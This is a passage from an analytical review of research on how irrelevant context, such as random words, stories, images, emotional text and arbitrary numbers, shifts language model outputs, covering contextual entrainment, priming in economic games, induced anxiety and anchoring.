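1. They gave a model a question to complete, such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are". The model ranked "orange" highly and an unrelated word such as "Promotion" extremely low.
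2. They put the single word "Promotion" in front of the same question.
3. They compared the probability of "Promotion" as the next word in the two cases.

For a token $w$, a question $q$ and added context $c$, the change in log-probability is

$$\log \frac{\pi(w \mid c, q)}{\pi(w \mid q)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns. Entrainment means that this quantity is positive on average for tokens that appear in $c$. Without the added context, such tokens typically had probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001. The context multiplied them by 10 to 100, which is a change of 2.3 to 4.6 in natural logarithms. The effect appeared in all five models tested, which were GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters.

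Entrainment resembles a kind of copying that researchers already knew about, in which a model that has seen "A B" tends to continue with "B" when it sees "A" again. In entrainment, one earlier appearance of a word is enough to make the model more likely to repeat it, without a repeated "A" to prompt it, and even when the word has no connection with the question.

Meaning still affects the strength of entrainment. False statements, such as one that puts Japan in Africa, raised the probability of their words more than true statements did. Related context sometimes helped. Given "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football". When a sentence saying that Russian is the main language of Russia came first, it favoured words for Spanish. The added sentence showed what kind of answer was expected, though it contained no information about Argentina.

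Entrainment causes an error only if the repeated word scores higher than the right one, and often it scores far lower. Niu and colleagues report that, on questions about capital cities, the raw score of the right answer exceeded that of the distracting city by an average of 10.76 without added context and 7.69 with it. A gap in raw scores of $d$ makes one token $e^d$ times as likely as the other, so these average gaps correspond to odds of about 47,000 to 1 without the context and 2,200 to 1 with it. The distracting city rose from an average rank of 1,757th to 38th, and the right answer stayed in first place.

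### The attention heads behind it

Attention heads are units in a language model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them. To find the heads responsible for entrainment, Niu and colleagues attached a switch to each head and trained the switches to widen the gap between the right answer and the distracting one while turning off as few heads as possible.

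For capital cities, the search picked 36 heads, 3.5% of the total. With those heads turned off, the distracting city fell back to an average rank of 1,290th, and the model's other abilities declined little. The same procedure found a different set of 30 to 110 heads for each of 14 other relations, such as the colour of a fruit or the headquarters of a company. Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads are specific to the relation, though they noticed some overlap.

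Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the work to whole sentences and 26 models. They took a sentence $c$ of $n$ tokens and averaged the change in log-probability over its tokens:

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \frac{\pi(c_i \mid c, q, c_{<i})}{\pi(c_i \mid q, c_{<i})}$$

Here $c_{<i}$ is the part of the sentence before token $i$. For example, when the context contains "Paris is part of France", a model becomes more likely to answer a question about Tokyo by repeating that sentence.

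This measure probably includes ordinary copying as well as entrainment. The model sees the beginning of the sentence before predicting each later word, so after reading "Paris is part of" it can continue the familiar sequence. Niu and colleagues had distinguished their effect from this "A B" pattern.

Liu and Chu also searched for heads to turn off in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They found a separate set for each of 16 relations, then kept the heads that appeared in at least half of those sets, which made up 2% to 4% of each model's heads. The table gives averages over the six models. Accuracy is the share of factual questions that the models answered correctly in their own words, measured with and without an irrelevant true statement in the context.

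| Heads turned off | Entrainment | Accuracy without the statement | Accuracy with it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% | 16.8 points |
| Random heads | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% | 14.6 points |
| Each relation's own heads | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% | 8.6 points |
| Shared heads | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% | 10.7 points |

Turning off each relation's own heads removed almost all the entrainment but only about half of the loss in accuracy. So entrainment probably causes some of the distraction, while the rest comes from something this measure misses. Turning off the shared heads reduced entrainment less, but it also did less damage elsewhere and left the models more accurate overall when the statement was present.

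The shared heads are evidence against the view that each relation has its own mechanism. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested that view more directly, with 19 relations on Llama-3.1-8B. They searched for sets of 80 heads, using either one relation or a mixture of all 19, and measured how much turning off each set restored the right answer's lost lead. A value of 1 means the lead was fully restored, and a higher value means it ended up larger than it was before the loss.

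The 80 heads from the mixture scored 1.46 on average, slightly more than the 1.40 for heads found on the same relation as the test. At least one single-relation search also found 75 of those 80 heads. A single-relation set shared about 33 heads with the mixed set, compared with 6 expected by chance. Heads that the single-relation searches rarely found had almost no effect, scoring 0.08.

The relation still made some difference, as heads selected using one relation worked best on that relation, less well on similar ones and worst on unrelated ones. Zheng and Shi conclude that a common core of heads accounts for most of the effect and that smaller groups of heads adapt it to particular relations. This explains the earlier results well, because searches that select partly different heads can still find the same core. Zheng and Shi obtained similar results on two other models of about the same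 size.

If the heads in the common core respond to many kinds of context, they might also affect how a model processes random symbolic text such as a hexagram. Heads that worked only for particular relations would have little effect, because a hexagram doesn't state facts about capitals or fruit. None of these studies tested divination text, and outside researchers can't run the same search on Claude Opus 4.6, the model that played Han, because Anthropic hasn't released its weights.

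The effect of model size is also unsettled. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied two older model families with up to 13 billion parameters. The largest models were four times as resistant to false claims as the smallest, but twice as prone to copying arbitrary tokens. Liu and Chu found that larger models were somewhat less likely to repeat a whole opinion or true statement, but slightly more likely to repeat a false one, which conflicts with Kukreja and Sah's result on false claims. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so neither reliably predicts how a much larger model would behave.

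### From repeated words to changed moves

Under entrainment, an agent that reads hexagram 6, Conflict, should become more likely to use words such as "conflict", "halfway" and "counsel" in what it writes next. Han often cites its readings, which fits this prediction, but the instruction to interpret them would be enough to explain the citations.

Hexagram 6 won't necessarily change how Han moves its armies. It directly raises the probability of an order only if it contains the words used in that order, such as "hold" or the name of a territory. The tarot spreads are a better test because some of their cards carry the label "hold", which is also an order in the game. If entrainment strongly affected Han's orders, a spread with that label should have led to more holding, but Chan found no association between the labels and the orders.

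One likely reason is that "hold" is already in the context, because the agent has to know which orders it can give and may have used the word in its own reasoning. One more appearance on a card may then add very little. The agent also reasons about the board before it gives an order, and the arguments for a move may matter far more than one word from the card.

In principle, though, entrainment could matter more in an open choice than in a question of fact. The distracting sentence about capitals made the wrong city about 21 times as likely relative to the right one, but the right one had such a large lead that this did no harm. If an agent were evenly split between two orders, the same boost to one of them would raise its probability from 50% to 96%. An agent that strongly prefers one order would hardly be affected. Experimenters are therefore most likely to detect entrainment in positions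 where repeated control runs already produce different orders.

Liu and Chu provide some evidence that context can shift choices with no right answer. They asked six models questions from an international survey of values, such as how important family is, after showing them an opinion that supported or opposed the position in a different question. Models whose original answer was on the supporting side stayed there 82% of the time after a supporting opinion and 73% after an opposing one. Models whose original answer was on the opposing side stayed there 64% of the time after an opposing opinion and 55% after a supporting one.

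In both comparisons, the results differed by about 9 percentage points depending on which opinion the model read, so this is a draw effect and not merely the result of adding text. The measurement is rough because a program judged each answer by its similarity to two prepared statements. Even when the context was the model's own earlier answer, the side the program assigned changed in 6% of cases for supporting answers and 21% for opposing ones. The models were also small and answered immediately, without planning several moves ahead.

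Repeated words may not be the main cause of such shifts in large models. Liu and Chu found that as models grew, the context raised the probability of its own sentences less and that of similar sentences more. In the Qwen3 family, an opinion on one question raised the log-probability of a supporting answer to another by 0.06 per token in the smallest model and 0.27 in the largest. Answers that matched neither the context nor the question gained even more probability, so the models may have been picking up the style of an opinion as much as its position.

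Researchers could separate the effect of a word from the effect of advice by giving an agent the same position many times, each time with one of three sentences in its context: "hold your position", "stay where you are" or "hold the door". If entrainment drives the agent's orders, the first and third sentences should make it hold more often, since both contain "hold". If the agent responds to the advice, only the first two should.

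## Priming by stories, images and emotional narratives

Priming occurs when earlier text or images shift a choice toward their theme without giving a reason for it. For example, an agent might share more money with strangers after reading a fable about teamwork. Priming can occur without distraction or entrainment, because the choice needs no right answer and the agent needn't repeat any words from the fable. Chan's suggestion that gloomy tarot cards gradually made Han defensive is a claim about priming.

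Psychologists distinguish two kinds of priming in people. In semantic priming, a person who has just seen the word "nurse" recognises "doctor" faster. Social priming is the bolder claim that a passing cue changes what people do. In its best-known experiment, people who had read words associated with old age walked more slowly afterwards. An agent that changes its moves after reading a story would be a counterpart to social priming, for which the human evidence is poor.

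*Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 attempts to repeat social priming experiments as closely as possible. Of the 18 attempts that included an author of the original experiment, 12 succeeded. None of the 52 attempts by independent teams did, and their average effect was almost exactly zero. A large meta-analysis from 2023 concluded that the social priming effect is real, but Mac Giolla and colleagues point out that an average of biased studies will also be biased.

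Experimenters' expectations can produce such results, as the walking experiment illustrates. Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated it with automatic timing and more participants and found no effect. They then led half of their experimenters to expect slower walking and half to expect faster walking. Participants walked more slowly only when the experimenter expected them to.

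Research on humans therefore gives little reason to expect that stories will prime LLMs. It also gives little reason to rule this out, because a person sees a cue once and may forget it, while a story stays in a model's context.

### Stories in a public goods game

Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Stories*, tested stories on groups of four agents, all based on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The agents played a public goods game for five rounds. In each round, every agent received ten tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pool. The software multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally, so an agent that contributed $t$ tokens earned

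$$\pi = 10 - t + \frac{1.5 \sum_i t_i}{4}$$

The possible payoffs create a conflict between the group and the individual:

- If all four contribute everything, the pool grows from 40 to 60 and each agent earns 15.
- If nobody contributes, each agent keeps its 10.
- If one agent withholds its tokens and the others contribute everything, the pool grows from 30 to 45. Each agent's share is 11.25, and the one that withheld also keeps its 10, for a total of 21.25.

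An agent gets back only 0.375 for each token it contributes, so it earns the most in any single round by keeping its tokens. Over several rounds, it may still benefit from contributing if this encourages the others to keep contributing.

Each agent received one of twelve prompts before the first round. Eight contained a summary of a story about cooperation, such as one about an old man and his sons. The other four were for comparison: no story, an instruction to maximise the agent's own reward, and two nonsense stories. Großmann and colleagues ran 100 games for each prompt, giving all four agents the same one. They repeated these games with one player programmed never to contribute, and ran others in which each agent received a randomly chosen prompt.

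| Prompt | Tokens contributed, same prompt for all | Tokens contributed, one player never gives | Five-round payoff in mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own reward | 48% | 50% | 90.9 |
| No story | 55% | 49% | 73.8 |
| Nonsense stories (average of two) | 69% | 60% | 69.5 |
| Cooperative stories (average of eight) | 86% | 61% | 66.1 |
| The old man and his sons | 96% | 61% | 63.6 |

When everyone shared a cooperative story, contributions were 31 percentage points higher than with no story. But nonsense stories raised them by 14 points, almost half as much, and one of the two nonsense stories did slightly better than the story based on the *Odyssey*. A large part of the result is therefore a presence effect, since a nonsense story has no coherent theme to push an agent toward.

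The remaining 17 points are better evidence for priming. With 100 games per prompt, chance differences between games hardly matter, but the experiment compares only ten stories. Of the 45 possible pairs of stories, two have an average as low as that of the nonsense stories, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. This is suggestive but not overwhelming.

The theme of the story made almost no difference when one player never contributed. The average advantage of cooperative stories over nonsense shrank from 17 points to about one, although Großmann and colleagues describe the ranking of the stories as broadly unchanged. A likely explanation is that a shared story leads the agents to contribute generously at first, and they continue because the pool grows. With a permanent free rider in the group, returns are poor and the agents cut back, whichever story they have read.

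The agents apparently responded less to the incentives. In a group of 32, a contributed token returns less than 0.05 to its giver, so the incentive to withhold is even stronger than in a group of four. Yet contributions in the larger groups were slightly higher under all eight cooperative stories and about the same with no story.

In the mixed groups, the agents told to maximise their own reward earned far more than those with cooperative stories, because the stories still led the cooperative agents to contribute more. Everyone in a group receives the same share of the pool, so an agent that contributes one token less than another finishes one token ahead.

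The payoffs in Großmann and colleagues' experiment suggest that giving agents different stories changed who profited from contributions but left the total about the same, although they conclude that collaboration declines. If a group contributes a share $c$ of its tokens, its members earn $50 + 25c$ on average over five rounds. The average payoff across the twelve prompts in mixed groups was 69.4, which implies that agents contributed about 77% of their tokens, compared with 78% in groups with a shared prompt.

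### A prompt that told agents to be influenced

The experiment has a serious flaw as a test of priming. Each agent read in its prompt that its behaviour "is influenced by the following bedtime story", which its mother had read to it every night. An agent that reads this and then a fable about teamwork has reason to cooperate, because the user has described a character and the fable shows how that character would act. The story then works as a persona rather than as random symbolic text. The prompt also states the experimenters' expectation directly, whereas in the walking experiment such expectations may have reached the participants through subtle cues.

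The nonsense stories are a partial check because they contained no behaviour to imitate and still raised contributions. However, the introduction's mention of a mother and a nightly bedtime story may itself suggest a kindly character. Großmann and colleagues didn't test the introduction without a story or a story without the introduction, so their results can't separate the effects of the two.

The researchers are cautious about the cause and don't interpret the results as human-like priming. They note that the cooperative stories contain many words related to teamwork, and they didn't match the stories for emotional tone or complexity.

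The introduction may help explain why these stories had such a clear effect when Chan detected none from hexagrams. Han's prompt also required the agent to use the reading, but a hexagram is hard to translate into orders. In the public goods game, agents decided only how much to give, and all eight cooperative stories encouraged giving. The model was different too, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

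### Kind and selfish images

Images provide a cleaner test because an experimenter can show one without mentioning it. *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models* (Ong, 2026) used this approach with six models that accept both images and text. Each model chose whether to cooperate or defect on the opening move of a Prisoner's Dilemma while an unrelated image was in its context. Ong used AI image generators to make 30 pictures of kind, helpful people and 30 of selfish, aggressive people, and collected 200 moves for each picture.

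| Model | Defected after kind images | Defected after selfish images | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.6% | 7.0% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.7% | 96.7% | 5.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 29.8% | 38.4% | 8.6 |
| Pixtral-12B | 63.2% | 73.3% | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 79.4% | 79.5% | 0.1 |

Five of the six models defected significantly more often after the selfish images. Ong averaged the 200 moves for each picture and counted each picture as one observation. This averaging removes most of the noise, which is partly why the standardised effects Ong reports are large. In practical terms the effects are modest, at about 1 to 10 percentage points.

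The presence of an image sometimes mattered more than its content. Pixtral defected 37% of the time with no image, 63% of the time with a kind one, and slightly more often than that with a selfish one. Comparing only the first two conditions would wrongly suggest that pictures of kindness make Pixtral selfish, when the increase came from having an image at all. Ong noticed that some models reacted to any image but didn't investigate why.

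Ong also tried to remove the effect by opening the request with "Ignoring the image". Only in GPT-4o did this reliably shrink the gap in defection between kind and selfish images. Claude, Qwen and Pixtral still defected more after the selfish images, so they probably weren't just trying to please a user who seemed to want them to consider the picture. The result is therefore better evidence of priming than the bedtime stories are.

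Asking for step-by-step reasoning worked better in the models where Ong could test it. The gap fell to 2.2 points in Qwen and 0.7 in Pixtral, neither statistically significant. But the same request also told the models to plan ahead and consider the other player's mind, and it raised overall defection by more than the pictures had. Qwen's average defection rate rose from 34% to 58% and Pixtral's from 68% to 81%.

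In a second experiment, the image was the game's payoff table, with mutual cooperation in green and mutual defection in red, or the reverse. Gemini 2.0 Flash defected 38% of the time when cooperation was green and 96% of the time when defection was green. The other models' defection rates changed by at most about 9 percentage points. However, green often marks a recommended option, so a model could reasonably take the colour as a relevant hint from whoever made the table. The experiment also used only one pair of tables.

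All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results don't establish how current models would react. Even among these six, susceptibility was not universal, since Llama didn't respond.

### A message about the game

A story or picture contains no information about the game an agent is playing. Text that does contain such information can have a much larger effect on the agent, as Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) found in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, which tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or one of three related games. In half of the set-ups, both agents sent a one-sentence message before each round. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they are free to send and don't commit the sender to anything.

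Lorè and colleagues found that messages reduced the rate at which agents switched actions between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%. Messages also changed which action agents preferred. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation rose from 59% to 82%. This 23-point increase is more than twice the largest difference between kind and selfish images, though the models and procedures weren't the same.

The fall in switching looks less impressive given how the agents behaved without messages. An agent that picked its action at random each round would switch at most half the time. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3 switched more than 90% of the time, mostly by alternating mechanically between the two actions. Messages broke this pattern and reduced switching by 83 percentage points in Qwen and 74 in Granite, compared with 15 in Gemma 2 and 8 in Falcon 3, the other two models. Messages significantly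 increased switching in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting.

Lorè and colleagues then tested whether the content of the messages mattered. They replayed recorded games, changing only the text immediately before each move, and used the model's action probabilities to calculate its expected rate of switching. One version contained unrelated facts, for example that the sky is blue and that seven is odd. Another presented the same facts as a message from the other player. The table gives the change in expected switching, in percentage points, compared with no message.

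| Text before the move | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other player's real message | −12.9 | −4.4 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Unrelated facts | −7.4 | −4.8 | +0.6 | −2.4 |
| Unrelated facts, labelled as the other player's message | +8.2 | +0.5 | +6.4 | +10.9 |

In Qwen, unrelated facts produced more than half the effect of a real message, and in Falcon they produced slightly more. So irrelevant text can steady an agent's choices even when the text has no theme that could prime the agent. These effects are much smaller than the effect in complete games because they reflect only the latest message, while in a complete game the earlier messages have also shaped the history.

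The label mattered even more than the text. Attributing the same facts to the other player increased expected switching in every model compared with no message, possibly because the label makes the facts informative. A partner that talks about the colour of grass before a negotiation may be unreliable. Similarly, an agent that receives oracle text as advice might respond to being given advice, whatever the text says.

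### Reported anxiety

Experiments with emotional text often measure a model's self-reports. These might indicate anxiety even if the model's decisions stay the same, or show nothing unusual when its decisions change, so self-reports and decisions need separate evidence.

Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, gave twelve models a psychiatric anxiety questionnaire and kept the six that answered consistently, including GPT-4 and Claude 1. They then placed either an anxious text or a neutral factual text before the questions. All six reported more anxiety after the anxious texts than after the neutral ones.

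For the second measure, Coda-Forno and colleagues used ambiguous questions about social groups. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab on Uber, and the model has to say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that the question doesn't give enough information, and naming either person counts as biased.

Anxious and neutral texts both made biased answers more likely than no text did, and their effects were statistically indistinguishable. In a regression that held the questionnaire score fixed, anxious texts multiplied the odds of a biased answer by about 1.9 and neutral texts by about 2.0. The benchmark counts every unjustified guess as bias, so the cause could be distraction, with any extra text making a model more likely to answer a question it should decline.

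Coda-Forno and colleagues emphasise a different finding from the regression, that texts which produced higher anxiety scores also produced more bias. That relationship was statistically significant but weak. If the regression used the questionnaire's 1-to-4 scale, going from the lowest to the highest possible score would multiply the odds of bias by only about 1.3. GPT-4 and Claude 1 didn't show the relationship, possibly because their training data included the benchmark, which OpenAI had confirmed for GPT-4.

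Later work concentrated on the questionnaires. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues had GPT-4 rate statements such as "I am tense" after reading about a traumatic experience. The total score, which can range from 20 to 80, averaged 30.8 with no story and 67.8 across five trauma stories, which would count as high anxiety in a person. A story about a car accident raised it to 61.6 and one about military service to 77.2. When a relaxation exercise followed the story, the average fell to 44.4. Neutral texts raised the score less than any of the trauma stories.

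GPT-4's answers depended on the content of the story, since five texts of similar length and style produced different scores. But the stories were in the first person and came immediately before each statement, so GPT-4 may have answered as the narrator, which would be a sensible way to continue the text. Ben-Zion and colleagues call "anxiety" a metaphor for the model's answers. They didn't test whether the stories changed any decision, so their results don't show that an agent would act differently after reading about an accident.

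### From emotion to choice

Researchers can also look for representations of emotion concepts inside the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). According to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), they found 171, for concepts such as curiosity and desperation. These representations follow the emotional tone of the context and influence what the model writes, though Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude feels anything. A sad story could therefore affect a model's choices even if the model never describes itself as sad.

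A model won't necessarily react as a sad person would. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* argues that emotions in people and animals reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas Claude's emotion representations change its output without doing this. It also notes that human emotions lack uniform neural signatures, unlike the consistent patterns found in Claude. Findings about frightened or angry people can therefore suggest hypotheses about LLMs, but each hypothesis needs its own test.

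In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) induced emotions in models either by describing the emotion in the prompt or by adding a numerical pattern associated with it to the model's internal activity. In one task, a small version of Qwen3 chose between a certain sum and a gamble, such as $5 for sure or a 10% chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average. The model normally took whichever option was worth more.

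A prompt describing fear made the model refuse almost every gamble, however favourable, and milder wording didn't reliably moderate the effect. With the internal pattern for fear, the model gambled less but still responded to the size of the payoff, much as frightened people do. The prompt may have had such an extreme effect because the model was obeying what it took to be a request. In a sample of reasoning that Tak and colleagues print, the model works out that it should gamble, then declines "since the user wants me to show fear". The bedtime stories may have produced the same kind of obedience.

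The prompts also didn't always shift the model's choices the way emotions shift people's. Sadness makes people less averse to bets with unknown odds, but a prompt describing sadness made the model slightly more averse to them. The model's internal pattern for sadness made it less averse, as sadness does in people.

Experimenters can avoid such an obvious request by using a scene that never names the emotion. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (July 2026), Ho, Zhu and colleagues had models write short scenes that would evoke anger, anxiety, sadness or happiness. They inserted each scene into the context as something the model itself had said. The models' ratings of the scenes placed the emotions roughly where people would. However, two of the six models mixed up anger and sadness, and the researchers left those two models out of the main experiment.

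The other four played the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game that psychologists use to study how people learn from losses. The player draws 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 per card but lose money in the long run because of heavy penalties. The other two pay $50 per card and make money in the long run. The score is the number of draws from the good decks minus the number from the bad ones.

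Ho and colleagues built three kinds of agent from each model. The simplest read a list of earlier results, the second also reasoned briefly before each draw, and the third wrote notes on strategy and carried them forward. All three learned to prefer the good decks. On average, the induced emotions had no significant effect on their scores, and in most combinations of model and agent, ordinary variation between games was larger than any effect of emotion.

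The null result does not rule out moderate effects. With 18 games per condition, a comparison between two conditions would reliably detect only a difference of nearly one standard deviation or more. The scene also appeared only once, before the game, while the record of wins and losses kept growing. An effect on the first few draws could easily disappear from the final score.

After finding no general pattern, Ho and colleagues looked for such early influences, focusing on anger because it had produced the most distinct ratings. Anger seemed to make it harder for agents that kept strategy notes to recover from a bad start. Among those that favoured the bad decks in the first 20 draws, agents with an angry scene in their context improved less over the next 20. This was significant only for GPT-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, so the paper's broader claim that anger makes agents less sensitive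 to penalties rests mainly on one model.

Anger also affected how soon the simplest agents settled on a deck, which Ho and colleagues defined as first choosing it three times in a row. Angry agents settled about 11 rounds earlier than neutral ones with Qwen2.5-7B ($p = 0.0003$), but later with GPT-oss-20b. Twelve combinations of model and agent, each with three measures of play (decks explored, time of settling and score), give 36 possible comparisons. The Qwen result would survive a correction for that many tests, but the GPT-oss-20b result wouldn't, so the evidence that anger had opposite effects on the two models is much weaker than the evidence that it changed Qwen's play. Even with Qwen, settling earlier didn't reliably raise or lower the score in the draws that followed.

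## Anchoring on arbitrary numbers

Anchoring is the pull of a numerical estimate toward a number seen earlier. It is the easiest effect of arbitrary text to measure because the random item and the answer are on the same scale. For example, an estimate of 45 is 20 away from an anchor of 65. A tarot card such as the Three of Swords has no obvious distance from an order to hold, so an experimenter would first have to decide what the card recommends.

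### The wheel of fortune

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which people estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Each participant first watched a wheel of fortune that looked fair but could stop only at 10 or 65. Participants judged whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) uses this gap as a human benchmark for language models.

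The anchoring index divides the difference between the median estimates by the difference between the anchors:

$$\frac{\text{median}_{\text{high}} - \text{median}_{\text{low}}}{\text{anchor}_{\text{high}} - \text{anchor}_{\text{low}}} = \frac{45 - 25}{65 - 10} \approx 0.36$$

An index of 0 means the anchor doesn't affect the estimates. An index of 1 means the estimates move as far as the anchor does, as they would if everyone repeated it. A negative index means they move in the opposite direction.

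The index compares one number with another, so it captures a draw effect but can't detect a presence effect. If seeing any number made people guess 10 points higher, both medians would rise equally and the index would stay at 0.36.

### How the number reaches the reader

Experimenters present anchors in several ways, not all of which resemble a random draw. A comparative anchor comes with a question about it, such as "Is it higher or lower than 2500?" before an estimate of how many fjords Norway has. An embedded anchor is part of the question's wording. An incidental anchor only appears near the question, as when "The slot machine stopped on 114" precedes a question about the weight of a pelican.

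A comparative anchor can be a reasonable hint. Someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords probably considers 2,500 plausible, so a reader who knows little about fjords may be right to move their estimate toward it. An embedded number can be a hint for the same reason. The slot machine in the incidental anchor provides no information about pelicans, so only that kind of anchor meets the "no information" condition for random symbolic text.

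In the wheel experiment, people could see that the number came from a chance device, but they had to consider it as a possible answer to make the comparison. Han's prompt in the Warring States experiment has a similar structure, since Han must interpret a randomly drawn hexagram before it gives any orders.

### What models do with irrelevant numbers

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) introduces SynAnchors, a test with 60 questions for comparative anchors and 40 for incidental ones. Most models answered each question 100 times per condition. A question with a comparative anchor counted as anchored if the answers after the high and low numbers differed significantly and the index exceeded 0.4. A question with an incidental anchor counted if the answers with and without the number differed significantly and by more than 20% on average.

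| Model | Anchored by a comparative number | Anchored by an incidental number |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 33% | 5% |

Larger models were much less sensitive to incidental numbers, and the 5% for Qwen3-235B is only two questions out of 40. The two columns aren't directly comparable because their questions and criteria differ. Even the wheel experiment would not count as anchoring under the rule for comparative numbers, because its index of 0.36 is below the 0.4 threshold.

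The criterion for incidental numbers is also a poor test of anchoring, because it measures how much an answer changes but not whether it moves toward the anchor. Answers that vary a lot from run to run can easily differ by 20% on average without an anchor, so the significance test is the main protection against false positives. This test may be too lenient, because Huang and colleagues discarded the highest and lowest 15% of the values. If they did so before an ordinary t-test, as their description suggests, the remaining values would understate how much the answers vary. With normally distributed answers and no real effect, about one question in five would then be significant at the 5% level. The high rates for small models may therefore partly reflect noise.

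Valencia-Clavijo avoided sampling noise by reading probabilities directly from six small open models, the largest being Llama-2-7B. The prompts closely followed the wheel experiment, including the comparison, but asked about other groups of countries. For each prompt, Valencia-Clavijo computed the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% and took the probability-weighted average. Raising the anchor from 10 to 65 raised this average by about 7 percentage points in the median model, an index of 0.13. Individual results varied widely, and Llama-2-7B occasionally shifted in the opposite direction to the anchor.

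An index based on averages can't distinguish a shift in judgment from copying. Suppose a model repeats the anchor 13% of the time and otherwise answers as if it had never seen it. The average then moves by 13% of 55, or about 7 points, which matches the result for the median model. Contextual entrainment could produce such copying because it makes the anchor a more likely answer. The median answer would barely move, so reporting it alongside the average, or reporting the full distribution, could reveal the difference.

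Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, have the cleanest design for incidental numbers. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the right answer, a low anchor and a high anchor. Each question followed a sentence that mentioned a slot machine and contained one of the two anchors. In the control version, a string of X's with the same number of tokens replaced the anchor, so that only the number was removed.

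The table shows how far the average answer moved from the control, as a share of the range of the options. That range runs from the low anchor to the high anchor, so the difference between the shifts under the two anchors roughly equals the anchoring index.

| Model | After the low anchor | After the high anchor | Approximate index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | +0.13 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.14 | +0.20 | 0.34 |
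| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.04 | +0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.06 | +0.02 | 0.09 |

An irrelevant number can shift a model's answers even when the model isn't asked to consider it. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the effect is almost as strong as in the wheel experiment, while in the Llama models it is about a quarter as strong. The result also depends on the number of options. When Owusu and colleagues offered only two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct moved away from the high anchor by 0.42 of the range. Low anchors lowered the answer and high anchors raised it, as expected, in 2% of questions with two options and 66% with nine. An agent that chooses between two or three actions could therefore react quite differently from a model that picks a number from a long list.

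### Newer models and the role of confidence

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested more recent models on 50 factual questions. The prompt attributed a number to an unrelated random-number generator, asked whether the true value was higher or lower, and then asked for an estimate. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. Since the quantities ranged from small to very large, Jhang used logarithms:

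$$\frac{\ln(\text{estimate}_{\text{high}}) - \ln(\text{estimate}_{\text{low}})}{\ln(\text{anchor}_{\text{high}}) - \ln(\text{anchor}_{\text{low}})}$$

Qwen3-8B, a small model that Jhang ran without extended reasoning, had an anchoring index of 0.95. The high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, and Qwen's estimates were typically 2.15 times as high after the high anchor as after the low one, so the model practically adopted the number it was given. The much larger gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0.04, which corresponds to estimates only 3% higher. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also had small indices. The indices for Sonnet and gpt-oss-120b were not significantly above zero.

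The prompt described these numbers as random, but they were always within a factor of 1.5 of the truth. A model that couldn't estimate the answer itself could have improved its accuracy by copying them. Qwen3-8B was still wrong to rely on numbers described as random, but the experiment doesn't show that doing so made its estimates worse.

Strong models may resist anchors on factual questions largely because they can already answer them correctly. In a preliminary round, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered so many questions correctly that Jhang didn't formally test them for anchoring. But confidence may matter more than knowledge. Owusu and colleagues cite an earlier study by two of them, Owusu and Feldman, which found that confident models can resist an anchor even when they are wrong, and that models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate.

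As with entrainment, a boost to one answer matters most when several answers are nearly tied, and agents often face such choices. A model can't have memorised whether Han should attack Wei or Qin, so a model with a low index on factual questions could still be affected by an arbitrary number when it decides how many armies to commit.

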